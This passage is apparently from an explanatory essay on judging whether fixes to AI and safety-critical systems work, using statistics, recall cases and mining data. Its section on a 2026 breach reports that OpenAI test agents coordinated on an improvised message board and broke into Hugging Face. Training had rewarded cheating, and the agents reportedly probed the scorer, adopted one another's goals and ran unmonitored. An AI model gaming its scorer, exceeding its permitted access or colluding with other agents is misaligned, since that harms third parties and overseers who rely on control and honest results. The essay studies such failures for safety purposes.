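If exposure changes, we should no longer expect an even split of incidents when the fix did nothing. Suppose the scribe handled twice as many consultations after the fix. If the harm rate stayed the same, two thirds of the incidents, or 10 of the 15, should fall in the later period. Only five did, which gives a p-value below 0.02, so the same two counts are now fairly good evidence of an improvement.

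A team can get larger numbers without waiting for more patients to be harmed by counting an earlier, more common step in the chain of events. In the invented fault tree for the penicillin case, 10,000 consultations with a reported allergy led to 110 wrong drafts and 11 wrong prescriptions. If wrong drafts fell to 55 after a fix, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall from 11 wrong prescriptions to 5 or 6 would be weak evidence that the fix worked. The team should still watch the later steps, because doctors who learn that the drafts have improved may stop reading them.

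Workplace safety has the same problem on a much larger scale. American companies have long judged their safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of work injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. It also found no discernible association between a company's injury rate and deaths.

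"Random" here means that differences in the rate over the periods companies usually compare mostly reflect chance, not that nobody could have prevented the injuries. For example, a firm with 500 full-time workers and a true rate of 1.0 would expect five injuries a year. With no change in safety, its yearly count would usually fall between 1 and 10, and its reported rate between 0.2 and 2.0. According to Construction Management, a trade magazine, the findings imply that a company needs tens of millions of working hours for a valid rate and shouldn't use short-term changes to judge a safety measure.

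### Why the worst category tends to improve

Teams usually fix the category with the most incidents, which can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a product has twenty categories of failure, each averaging ten incidents a quarter. In any one quarter, some will have more than ten by chance, and the highest will have about 16 on average. If the team responds with a change that does nothing, that category will still average ten incidents in the next quarter, an apparent improvement of nearly 40%.

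This is regression to the mean. The team picked the category partly because chance had raised its incident count, and that bad luck probably won't repeat. Categories do differ in risk, so the highest count usually reflects some real difference, but it still tends to overstate how bad the category is.

A team can avoid the error by using one set of data to choose the problem and another to measure it. For example, it could pick the worst category from January to March, use April to June as the baseline, and release the fix in July. Waiting three months to repair a dangerous failure would be wrong, but the team may be able to get a second baseline by auditing a random sample of the previous year's logs. It can also check what happened to other categories that had a bad quarter but received no fix.

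A test set can also make a fix look more effective than it was. If engineers build the test from prompts that the old model answered badly, a new model may do better on them simply because it fails on different prompts. Rerunning the old model on the finished test shows how much of its poor performance was due to chance. The team also needs fresh prompts, chosen without regard to either model's answers, to check whether the new model has failures that the test omits.

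### Comparison groups

Reports can go up after a successful fix. When the company announces the repair, doctors learn that the AI scribe invents allergies and start checking their notes for invented ones. Journalists ask patients for examples, and the support desk adds a category for the complaint. Each of these raises the share of incidents that get reported, even as the harm rate falls.

A comparison group can separate the two effects. Suppose the vendor installs the fix in half of its clinics, chosen at random, just as a newspaper publishes a story about false allergies:

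| | Reports before | Reports after |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics with the fix | 40 | 50 |
| Clinics without it | 40 | 100 |

Anyone who looked only at the clinics with the fix would conclude that it had made things worse. But the clinics without it had the same publicity, and their reports rose by a factor of 2.5. The effect of the fix is:

reduction = 1 − (growth with the fix ÷ growth without it)

This gives 1 − (1.25 ÷ 2.5), or 50%. The calculation assumes that the story affected reporting equally in both groups and that use changed equally in both. If the new version also shows a message asking doctors to check allergies, they will report a larger share of the errors, and the calculation will understate the benefit. Reviewers can avoid this problem by checking randomly chosen notes from both groups without knowing which version produced them.

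Releasing a fix in stages provides a comparison group with little extra work, because most software companies already release updates to a few users first. If the failure can kill someone, the company shouldn't hold back a repair it has good reason to trust. It can still randomise which clinics get the update on Monday and which on Thursday, although a few days will yield useful numbers only for common errors. The company should decide beforehand what would count as a new problem, and stop the release if the fix causes one.

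The comparison has to include other failure modes. An AI scribe that stops recording false allergies may do so by leaving out true ones as well. If a chatbot refuses to discuss suicide, it may give fewer undesired answers while people in distress move to another chatbot or get no help. A team that measured only the failure it had fixed would count both changes as successes.

### OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT

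OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives unusually detailed measurements of a fix. It covers conversations about suicide and self-harm, severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, in which a user's attachment to the chatbot displaces other people or obligations.

OpenAI first wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe each kind of conversation and the desired and undesired answers to it. Any response that does not fully comply with the guide is undesired, so the label would cover both failing to mention a helpline and encouraging someone to die. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers and rating the chatbot's responses. OpenAI then trained the default model on the desired behaviour, expanded access to crisis hotlines and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models.

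OpenAI ran detection systems on real traffic to estimate how often such conversations occur. This produced the 0.15% figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent used in the cross-industry self-harm estimate, and it found possible signs of psychosis or mania among 0.07% of weekly users. A detector that finds most of these rare cases also flags many harmless conversations, and OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can noticeably change the figures. False alarms matter less for the percentage reduction if harmless conversations seldom get undesired answers, because they dilute the rates before and after the fix equally. Missed conversations are more worrying, because the estimated reduction will be too large if the detector misses subtle signs of distress and the fix works worst on those.

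The company measured the results in three ways. These are the reductions in undesired responses:

| Type of conversation | Real traffic | Automated hard test | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated results come from scores OpenAI published as percentages of acceptable answers. In the test on psychosis and mania, for example, the score rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. The real-traffic and automated results compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model, so their column has a different baseline.

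The real-traffic figures are the most relevant to whether people got better answers, and they are much lower than the automated results for psychosis and emotional reliance. This isn't surprising, because OpenAI built its hard tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The taxonomies are another reason for caution, because OpenAI used them both to teach the model and to measure it, so any mistake in them would affect both the training and the score. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this, though pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of them.

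OpenAI reported the percentage reduction in real traffic but not the rates before and after. About 1,500 of every million weekly users would have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal intent. If 10% of those conversations had gone badly before the fix, a 65% reduction would leave about 52 bad ones, but if 1% had, it would leave about five. An engineer deciding whether to keep working on this failure would want to know which is closer. The self-harm reduction also combines the effects of the new model and the additional safeguards, so she couldn't tell how much each contributed.

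Even so, the 65% figure is a useful check on the cross-industry self-harm estimate, which is based on the assumption, taken from OpenAI's hard tests, that bad answers fell from 20% to 8% in October. The figure comes from real traffic and supports the size of that 60% reduction, but not the 20% or the 8%.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a good example of publishing results for failures that a fix wasn't meant to change. After the mental health training, the model improved in 12 of 13 categories of disallowed content, but its extremism score fell slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925. Its hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, rose from 49% to 52%. With that many questions, the rise probably isn't due to chance alone, but the mental health training didn't necessarily cause it.

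### Whether the improvement lasted

A later version can undo a fix. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that on hard tests of mental health and emotional reliance, the new default model for quick answers did slightly worse than the October version but better than the August version. In trials with real users, self-harm results were about the same as in October and mental health results were slightly better, but neither comparison was statistically reliable.

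The trials randomly gave some users the new model, which is the right design for removing the effect of news coverage and changes in who uses ChatGPT, but their size is a weakness. Suppose 100,000 users got each version for a week. About 150 in each group would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent. If the old model answered 5% of those badly and the new model 10%, there would be about 8 bad answers from the old model and 15 from the new one. That difference has a p-value of 0.21, so the trial would usually fail to detect a doubling of the failure rate. OpenAI acknowledges that its trials have wide error bars and continues measuring after launch.

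This matters because the hard tests and the trials have since given conflicting results more than once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the self-harm score fell from 0.923 to 0.895 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, while trials with real users found no increase in undesired responses. The same thing happened in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a statistically significant decline on a self-harm test with simulated users, but no increase in undesired responses in the trials. OpenAI says it will investigate the discrepancy.

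Either result could be misleading. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the new model may have become worse only in situations that real users rarely create. OpenAI also ran the August tests without the product's additional safeguards. But "no increase observed" is weak reassurance when the event is this rare, and a decline in the most difficult conversations could affect the people at greatest risk. It is sensible to treat the decline as a real fault until a large enough sample of traffic shows otherwise.

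Comparing published scores from different months is risky too. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.656 for nonviolent illicit behaviour in the March 2026 card and 0.907 two months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI cautions that results vary and that it uses the latest version of each older model. A reader who compared one model's March score with another's May score could easily mistake a change in measurement for a change in safety. Engineers should run the old and new versions together, on the same prompts and with the same grader.

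Running both versions on the same prompts allows a more sensitive test. OpenAI's May 2026 card uses the exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts on which the two versions got different results. Suppose two versions of a chatbot get the same result on 188 of 200 prompts. Of the other 12, the new version fails ten that the old one passed, and the old version fails two that the new one passed. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The score has fallen by only four percentage points, but the decline is probably real.

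OpenAI also tried to fix failures that remained after the October work. Some warning signs are clear only when the chatbot connects a request with something the user wrote in an earlier conversation. In May 2026 the company added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the chatbot can consult for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. This result comes from internal tests of difficult cases, so it doesn't provide a new figure for real traffic. OpenAI also checked ordinary chats for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol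 to challenging requests and refuses fewer harmless ones, but this claim also rests on internal tests and doesn't provide a figure for real traffic.

Outside researchers have also found large improvements and remaining problems. Transluce, a non-profit research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 variants of models from several companies. In its August 2026 results, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as by helping with a farewell note or writing a story whose details suggested that the user was planning their own death.

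Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, not in the apps where people had used them, so the size of the improvement in those apps is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised usage data to make the simulations more realistic. Still, the outside test agrees with OpenAI's estimate from real traffic, which is good evidence that answers to obvious crises improved.

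Another test shows why a single overall score isn't enough. The data company Scale AI had clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 dialogues, then tested 25 models on them. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. In about 35% of the dialogues, models recognised the distress without offering resources such as a hotline, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*. One measurement can't show whether any company's fix worked, but engineers can learn from it that better detection of distress would prevent few of these failures, and that they should work on what the chatbot does next.

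### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Chatbot companies mostly check their own fixes, but a regulator can check fixes to cars. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, spent two years investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* says the agency looked at roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was on. The agency found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security and that they could easily misuse it in situations it might not be able to handle.

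Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 and sent the cars a software update. The filing, as quoted by NHTSA, acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy text quoted by Teslarati includes more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to turn the steering function on and off, and additional checks on the driver, especially away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive would temporarily lose the function.

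Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate doesn't show whether the remedy made drivers pay more attention.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. The update therefore didn't prevent every crash, but we can't tell whether it prevented many without knowing how many miles the updated cars drove on Autopilot. Comparing the 20 with the earlier 1,000 doesn't help, because the two counts cover different periods and different numbers of cars.

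NHTSA's own tests are more informative. The update was supposed to reduce crashes by making drivers pay attention, so the agency could test the car's warnings to drivers directly instead of waiting for more crashes. With the driver-facing camera covered, it could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. That is a strong reason to doubt that the remedy works when the camera is covered, but the update may still have helped when the camera had a clear view.

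Two other facts reported from the inquiry would make crash counts harder to interpret. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could readily reverse it, so some "remedied" cars may have lacked some of the new protection. Tesla had also released later updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns. Auto Dealer Today says NHTSA would consider why these were not part of the recall. If crashes fell after both sets of changes, an analyst would need to know which settings and software each car had when it crashed to tell what had helped.

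### Waymo and the school buses

Some claims about a fix need less data. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses that had their stop signs out in Austin, Texas. Waymo changed its software and filed a recall in December 2025. The school district reported more violations afterwards, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

One confirmed recurrence in a repaired car is enough to refute a company's claim that the repair eliminated the failure. Testing the weaker claim that the failure has become rarer requires a rate, which for Waymo is the number of failures divided by the number of times its cars meet a stopped school bus. Those encounters drop to almost zero during school holidays, so two weeks without a failure in late December would provide very little evidence that the software had improved. Waymo's low overall crash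 rate doesn't show whether the fix worked either, because most of its miles involve no school bus.

A run without violations also has to be long enough to show that the fix worked. If a car encounters 300 stopped buses without a violation, we can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is no higher than about 1%. Waymo would need about 3,000 such encounters to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Simulations and closed-road tests can supply many of these encounters, but only if they reproduce the conditions in which the cars failed.

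### Strong and weak fixes

Long before the incident counts are large enough to analyse, a team can ask whether its fix is of a kind that tends to work. Hospitals often sort their responses to accidents by strength. A strong fix changes the equipment or the process so that safety doesn't depend on someone's attention. A weak one asks people to be more careful. For the scribe's false allergy entries, the range might look like this:

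| Strength | Fix | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The scribe can no longer fill in the allergy field | The software blocks every route to the field |
| Medium | The draft shows each allergy entry next to the matching words in the transcript | Doctors look, and the transcript is right |
| Weak | The clinic sends doctors an email about reading drafts | Doctors remember the email when they are busy |

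Hospitals know about this distinction but still choose weak fixes most often. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) rated 1,137 recommendations from investigations of serious incidents in the Australian state of Victoria as strong (8%), medium (44%) or weak (48%). The most common types were staff training and changes to policies or documents. These are cheap, and a manager can complete them within weeks, while redesigning equipment may need money and another organisation's agreement.

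The ratings classify recommendations by type and don't measure their results, so a good training course may achieve more than a badly designed machine. A strong rating doesn't guarantee that a fix will work. Waymo changed the software in every car, which is a strong type of fix because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering a rule, but cars still passed school buses afterwards. Tesla's remedy mixed the types. A more prominent alert depends on the driver noticing it, while suspending the steering function takes the choice away from the driver, although letting the driver reverse part of the remedy weakens it.

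The hospital scale also needs some adjustment for AI agents, since an agent can receive the same warning at the start of every task without becoming fatigued. Wang and colleagues found that specific warnings worked well on agents, but less well than requiring a user's confirmation. A written instruction to an agent is therefore a reasonable first repair while engineers build a block. They should measure the instruction's effect again whenever the model changes, because the next version may follow it less reliably.

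## Severe, new and diffuse failures that counts rank too low

A failure that nobody has recorded gets a priority score of zero, because the score multiplies severity by the number of recorded events. Zero is too low for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, a failure that only a newer model is capable of, or harm that builds up too slowly for anyone to report, so teams need other evidence to rank these.

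### What an empty record shows

Suppose a company tests a chatbot in n conversations, checks every answer, and never sees it recommend a lethal dose of a medicine. If the true rate of such answers is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is approximately:

upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ n

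The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After a million clean test conversations, the bound is 3 per million. If the chatbot handles a billion conversations a week, that bound allows up to 3,000 lethal recommendations a week. The true number may be zero, but this test can't show that. To bring the bound down to three a week, the company would need a billion clean test conversations.

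An absence of complaints is weaker evidence than a test with no failures, because in a test every answer is checked. If only 1% of failures lead to a complaint, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × 0.01). A million conversations without a complaint are then consistent with up to 300 failures per million, or 300,000 a week at a billion conversations a week.

The formula also assumes that every conversation is an independent draw from the same conditions. That is no longer true when a new model is released, because the clean conversations were with the old one. Attackers violate the assumption even more, because they don't choose questions at random. One attacker may try thousands of phrasings until something works and then post it online, so the number of failures could go from almost none to thousands a day without any change to the model.

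Similar conversations make the effective sample size, n, smaller than the number of conversations. If the million conversations came from 1,000 testers, and the failure depends mainly on how a person writes, n is closer to 1,000 than to a million. The company could then rule out only failures that affect more than about 0.3% of people.

### Whether fewer minor accidents mean fewer disasters

Disasters are too rare to count, so many companies count minor accidents instead. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and in 1931 proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many also assume that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so that preventing the minor ones prevents the major ones.

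Heinrich's original data no longer exist, and later counts give very different ratios. In confined spaces, one count found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. The ratio matters less to an engineer than whether minor and severe events have the same causes, and the research on that is mixed. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, cite one study that found different causes and another that found consistent ones.

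They then tested the triangle on more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines with more minor incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. The triangle also predicts that more serious incidents are stronger warnings, but the data showed this with only some of the ways the researchers graded severity.

A second analysis, *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and accounted for hours worked. Each additional near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal event the following year, compared with 4% for an injury that needed medical treatment but no time off and 2% for one that led to lost working days. Permanently disabling injuries showed no significant link, although under the triangle they should be the strongest predictor.

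These effects are small. If a mine has a 0.2% chance of a fatal event, ten more near misses would be associated with a chance of about 0.27%. The association also doesn't show that preventing minor accidents prevents deaths, because poor management could cause both. Better gloves, for example, would reduce hand cuts without changing the risk of an explosion.

Near misses probably predicted deaths partly because of how they are defined. US mines must report events such as roof falls, unplanned explosions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, even when nobody is hurt. These events are failures of the barriers that keep miners alive. In Hallowell and colleagues' study, the injury rate showed no discernible link with deaths. That rate also counts injuries unrelated to those barriers.

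A disaster can happen while injury rates are falling. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, quotes an official who said that mining injury rates had dropped each year since 2009. That period includes the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people.

The best-known example is BP's refinery in Texas City, where workers restarting a unit in March 2005 overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured. BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel reported in 2007 that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. It concluded that this had significantly hindered BP's perception of process risk. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as slips and falls, which a refinery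 can reduce without repairing its valves or gauges.

There were more relevant warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years and that BP had not investigated. Eight releases would hardly affect an injury rate, but investigating any one of them could have led an engineer to the hazard.

AI companies can make BP's mistake with user complaints. Fixing a chatbot's rude replies might halve complaints without changing the chance that an agent deletes a hospital's records. A minor failure is a useful indicator of disaster risk only if it can lead to a disaster, as a wrong allergy in a draft note can lead to a wrong prescription.

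### One breach and what investigators learned from it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation group METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

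A database would count this breach as one incident. If such incidents occur independently, one in a given period is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per period (a 95% interval), which is too wide a range to plan a budget on. Ranking by the harm that actually occurred wouldn't move the breach up much either, because the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face.

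The investigators learned much more by reading what the agents had written. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several contributing causes and the changes the company made in response:

| Contributing cause | Evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no solution | 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 (of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
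| Rewards for cheating | Probing outside the task became more common during a training run, and training reinforced it | Graders that assess how an agent completed a task |
| Agents adopting one another's goals | One agent dropped its objections when another told it to go ahead | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Missing monitors | Software that reads models' written reasoning covered many training runs but not this test | Monitoring of all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
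| Poor escalation | A team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling a related outage in July didn't know their significance | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run |

The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, so their 93% share of the discussion is strong evidence that they mattered. METR independently found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the test's designers hadn't meant to include. A company can't delete every unsolved task, because some are only difficult and belong in a hard test. Teaching agents to stop is therefore a better fix, if it works.

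The two investigations describe the motive a little differently. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, while METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. The difference matters for the fix because, if METR is right, hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents who could already produce them.

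Near misses also preceded the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the alert didn't stop the evaluation. An outside count of incidents would have been zero throughout May and June, even though OpenAI already had evidence of the behaviour that led to the breach.

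The changes delayed training and added to computing costs. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on new models. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers (Virtualization Review, 2026). For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

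A single incident was enough to justify this, because the reasons for it don't depend on how often a breach occurs. The training that rewarded cheating had shaped the whole model, the gap in monitoring applied to other tests too, and more capable models would do more damage under the same conditions. Agents with reduced safeguards in a hacking test may behave differently from agents in ordinary use, and OpenAI's own results partly support this. In a test built after the breach, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is a good reason not to expect breaches to be as frequent in customer use, but companies still have to run dangerous tests internally.

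The evidence that the changes would have helped is weaker than the evidence about the causes. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the investigation, so the monitors may do less well on a different kind of failure.

METR's inquiry also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned repairs, so the finding that training reinforced the behaviour rests on OpenAI's account. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies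 would address it. GovAI recommends making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, with follow-up checks on developers' repairs and rules on what data they must keep. This seems right, because an engineer can learn more from one well-investigated breach than from hundreds of short news summaries.

### Harms that produce no event

Some harms never produce an event that anyone could investigate. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of applicants from one group and 68% of equally qualified applicants from another. If 100,000 people in the second group apply, about 2,000 are refused loans they would have received at the first group's approval rate. None of them can tell that this is why they were refused, because the lender also refuses many people in the first group, so the database would have no record of the harm even if every applicant were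 willing to file a report.

Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. They also warn against treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred. Better reporting forms wouldn't solve this for the loans. A team can ask whether one affected person who knew everything that had happened to her could tell that the system had harmed her. If she couldn't, the team needs an audit or a survey instead of an incident record.

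An audit can detect the lender's two-point gap by comparing many decisions, but it would need about 8,400 comparable applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of doing so. With 100 from each, random variation would hide the gap. In a paired audit, which needs far fewer applicants, the analyst submits each application twice, changing only the detail that indicates the applicant's group. If 20 of 1,000 applications get a worse decision when they indicate the second group and none get a better one, chance is not a plausible explanation. But a paired audit can only find bias linked to the details the analyst changes, so it would miss a model that penalises people for a job history that is common in one group.

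Dependency on chatbots is harder to measure because it develops over months. Jiao and colleagues describe the case of a fourteen-year-old who formed a long relationship with a Character.AI companion and died by suicide in 2024. They point out that a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A filter that checks each reply separately can't detect such harm. They recommend evaluating whole sessions and auditing risks to children's development.

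That case entered the record because it ended in a death. A teenager who gradually stops seeing friends leaves no record, so a company has to survey its users to find out. Suppose it randomly gives 10,000 users a version that encourages long conversations and another 10,000 a version that doesn't. Three months later, 12% of the first group and 10% of the second say they see their friends less. If everyone answers, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among 100 million users, the same difference would be two million people.

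If only a fifth of users answer, the same difference would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the most dependent users might be more or less likely to reply than others. People may also misjudge their own habits. Without random assignment, a survey could also mislead because lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place. Companies shouldn't randomly assign users to a version they believe is harmful, but they can test a change they expect to help, such as shorter sessions, against the existing product.

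### Near-miss reports

Near misses are more common than disasters and happen earlier, so they are useful if the team judges them by what could have happened. If pharmacists catch 98% of the wrong doses an AI system suggests, and they report 98 in a year, about two more have probably reached patients. A wrong dose that only the pharmacist can stop deserves more attention than one that would also have to get past two doctors.

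As with other counts, a rise in near misses may only mean better reporting. In the mining data, Yorio and colleagues found that reported near misses were 67% higher in the year after a fatal event, while injuries showed no significant change. It's more likely that managers had started to report events they would previously have ignored than that the mines had become more dangerous.

Near-miss reports are useless unless someone with authority acts on them. OpenAI had its first warning about seven weeks before the breach. Whoever receives a report needs the power to stop the work, or a quick way to reach someone who can. Even a good reporting programme won't cover a failure that gives no warning, or one that destroys something the first time it happens.

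### Hazard analysis before release

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and asks how the system could cause it. In a method called system-theoretic process analysis, engineers take each action that a system can perform and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For an agent that manages prescriptions, the action might be cancelling an old medicine:

| Way the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
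| The agent doesn't do it when it should | The patient takes the old and new medicines together |
| The agent does it when it shouldn't | The patient loses a medicine she still needs |
| The agent does it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The old medicine stops a week before the new one arrives |
| The action stops too soon or continues too long | The agent cancels future refills but leaves one at the pharmacy |

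Engineers then look for conditions that could lead to each error and add a safeguard or a test. They can do this before the agent has treated anyone, and their list is as likely to include failures that few people would notice as ones that would make the news.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of frontier AI still make comparatively little use of established hazard and risk analysis. The technology is part of the difficulty, because a general-purpose model can write any program and use any tool its owner connects, while a prescription agent has a short list of actions. The paper also says that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

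A hazard analysis of OpenAI's test might have included the question of what an agent would do if its task had no solution, though that question is easier to think of in hindsight. The method depends on people thinking of the right questions, and it gives no probabilities, so a team can list 300 hazards and still not know which to work on.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from test samples

A company can sometimes estimate the rate of a behaviour that hasn't appeared in its tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) give a method that uses more information than whether each test passed. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful output. When that output is a specific text, they can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the text would appear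 only about once in a million attempts.

The highest probability found rises as the number of prompts grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually dangerous prompt. The researchers found that this rise follows a regular pattern. If p is the probability for the worst prompt, −ln p falls by about the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, it falls by a sixth:

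| Number of prompts | −ln p | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.6 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 8.0 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.7 | 1 in 800 |

The company would probably see no harmful output in a single run of its 1,000 test prompts. It could still predict that the worst of a million real prompts would produce the output about once in 800 attempts. The researchers fit the pattern to several of the most dangerous prompts, because a single one is too unreliable. Their forecasts held for up to three orders of magnitude more prompts, so tests on 1,000 prompts could inform a release that will receive about a million. They tested behaviours including power-seeking and help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

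This method improves on the 3/n bound, which ignores how close the model came to failing. But it needs test prompts that resemble those in real use, and an attacker's prompts will differ from them. The team also has to know which behaviour to look for. Nobody could have used the method to forecast the breach of Hugging Face from short, separate prompts, because the agents influenced one another over several days. A forecast for one model also doesn't apply to the next.

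### Dividing effort between recorded and unrecorded failures

An engineer could fairly object that recorded failures should come first, because they have hurt real people, while there is no limit to the disasters someone can imagine. Jiao and colleagues similarly value incident data because it ties lists of harms to failures that people have observed.

Hypothetical risks need evidence. If the company's own product has had no incident, the evidence can be a near miss, a forecast, a failure in a laboratory test, or an incident at another company with a similar system. For a scenario with none of these, the team should start with a cheap test instead of an expensive repair. Whoever proposes the scenario should also say in advance which test results would lower its priority, so that it doesn't stay on the list indefinitely.

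Rough numbers help show when a hypothetical failure deserves work. Suppose the online shop team's last funded repair prevents 30 units of harm per week of work. Someone suggests that the assistant could, under certain conditions, send every customer's data to a stranger. This would cause 200,000 units of harm, and ten weeks of work would halve the chance of it happening. If the chance is 1% over the coming year, the work prevents 0.01 × 200,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 units, or 100 per week. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only 10 per week. The work matches the last funded repair at a chance of 0.3%, so the team should start with whatever test would best show whether the true chance is above or below that.

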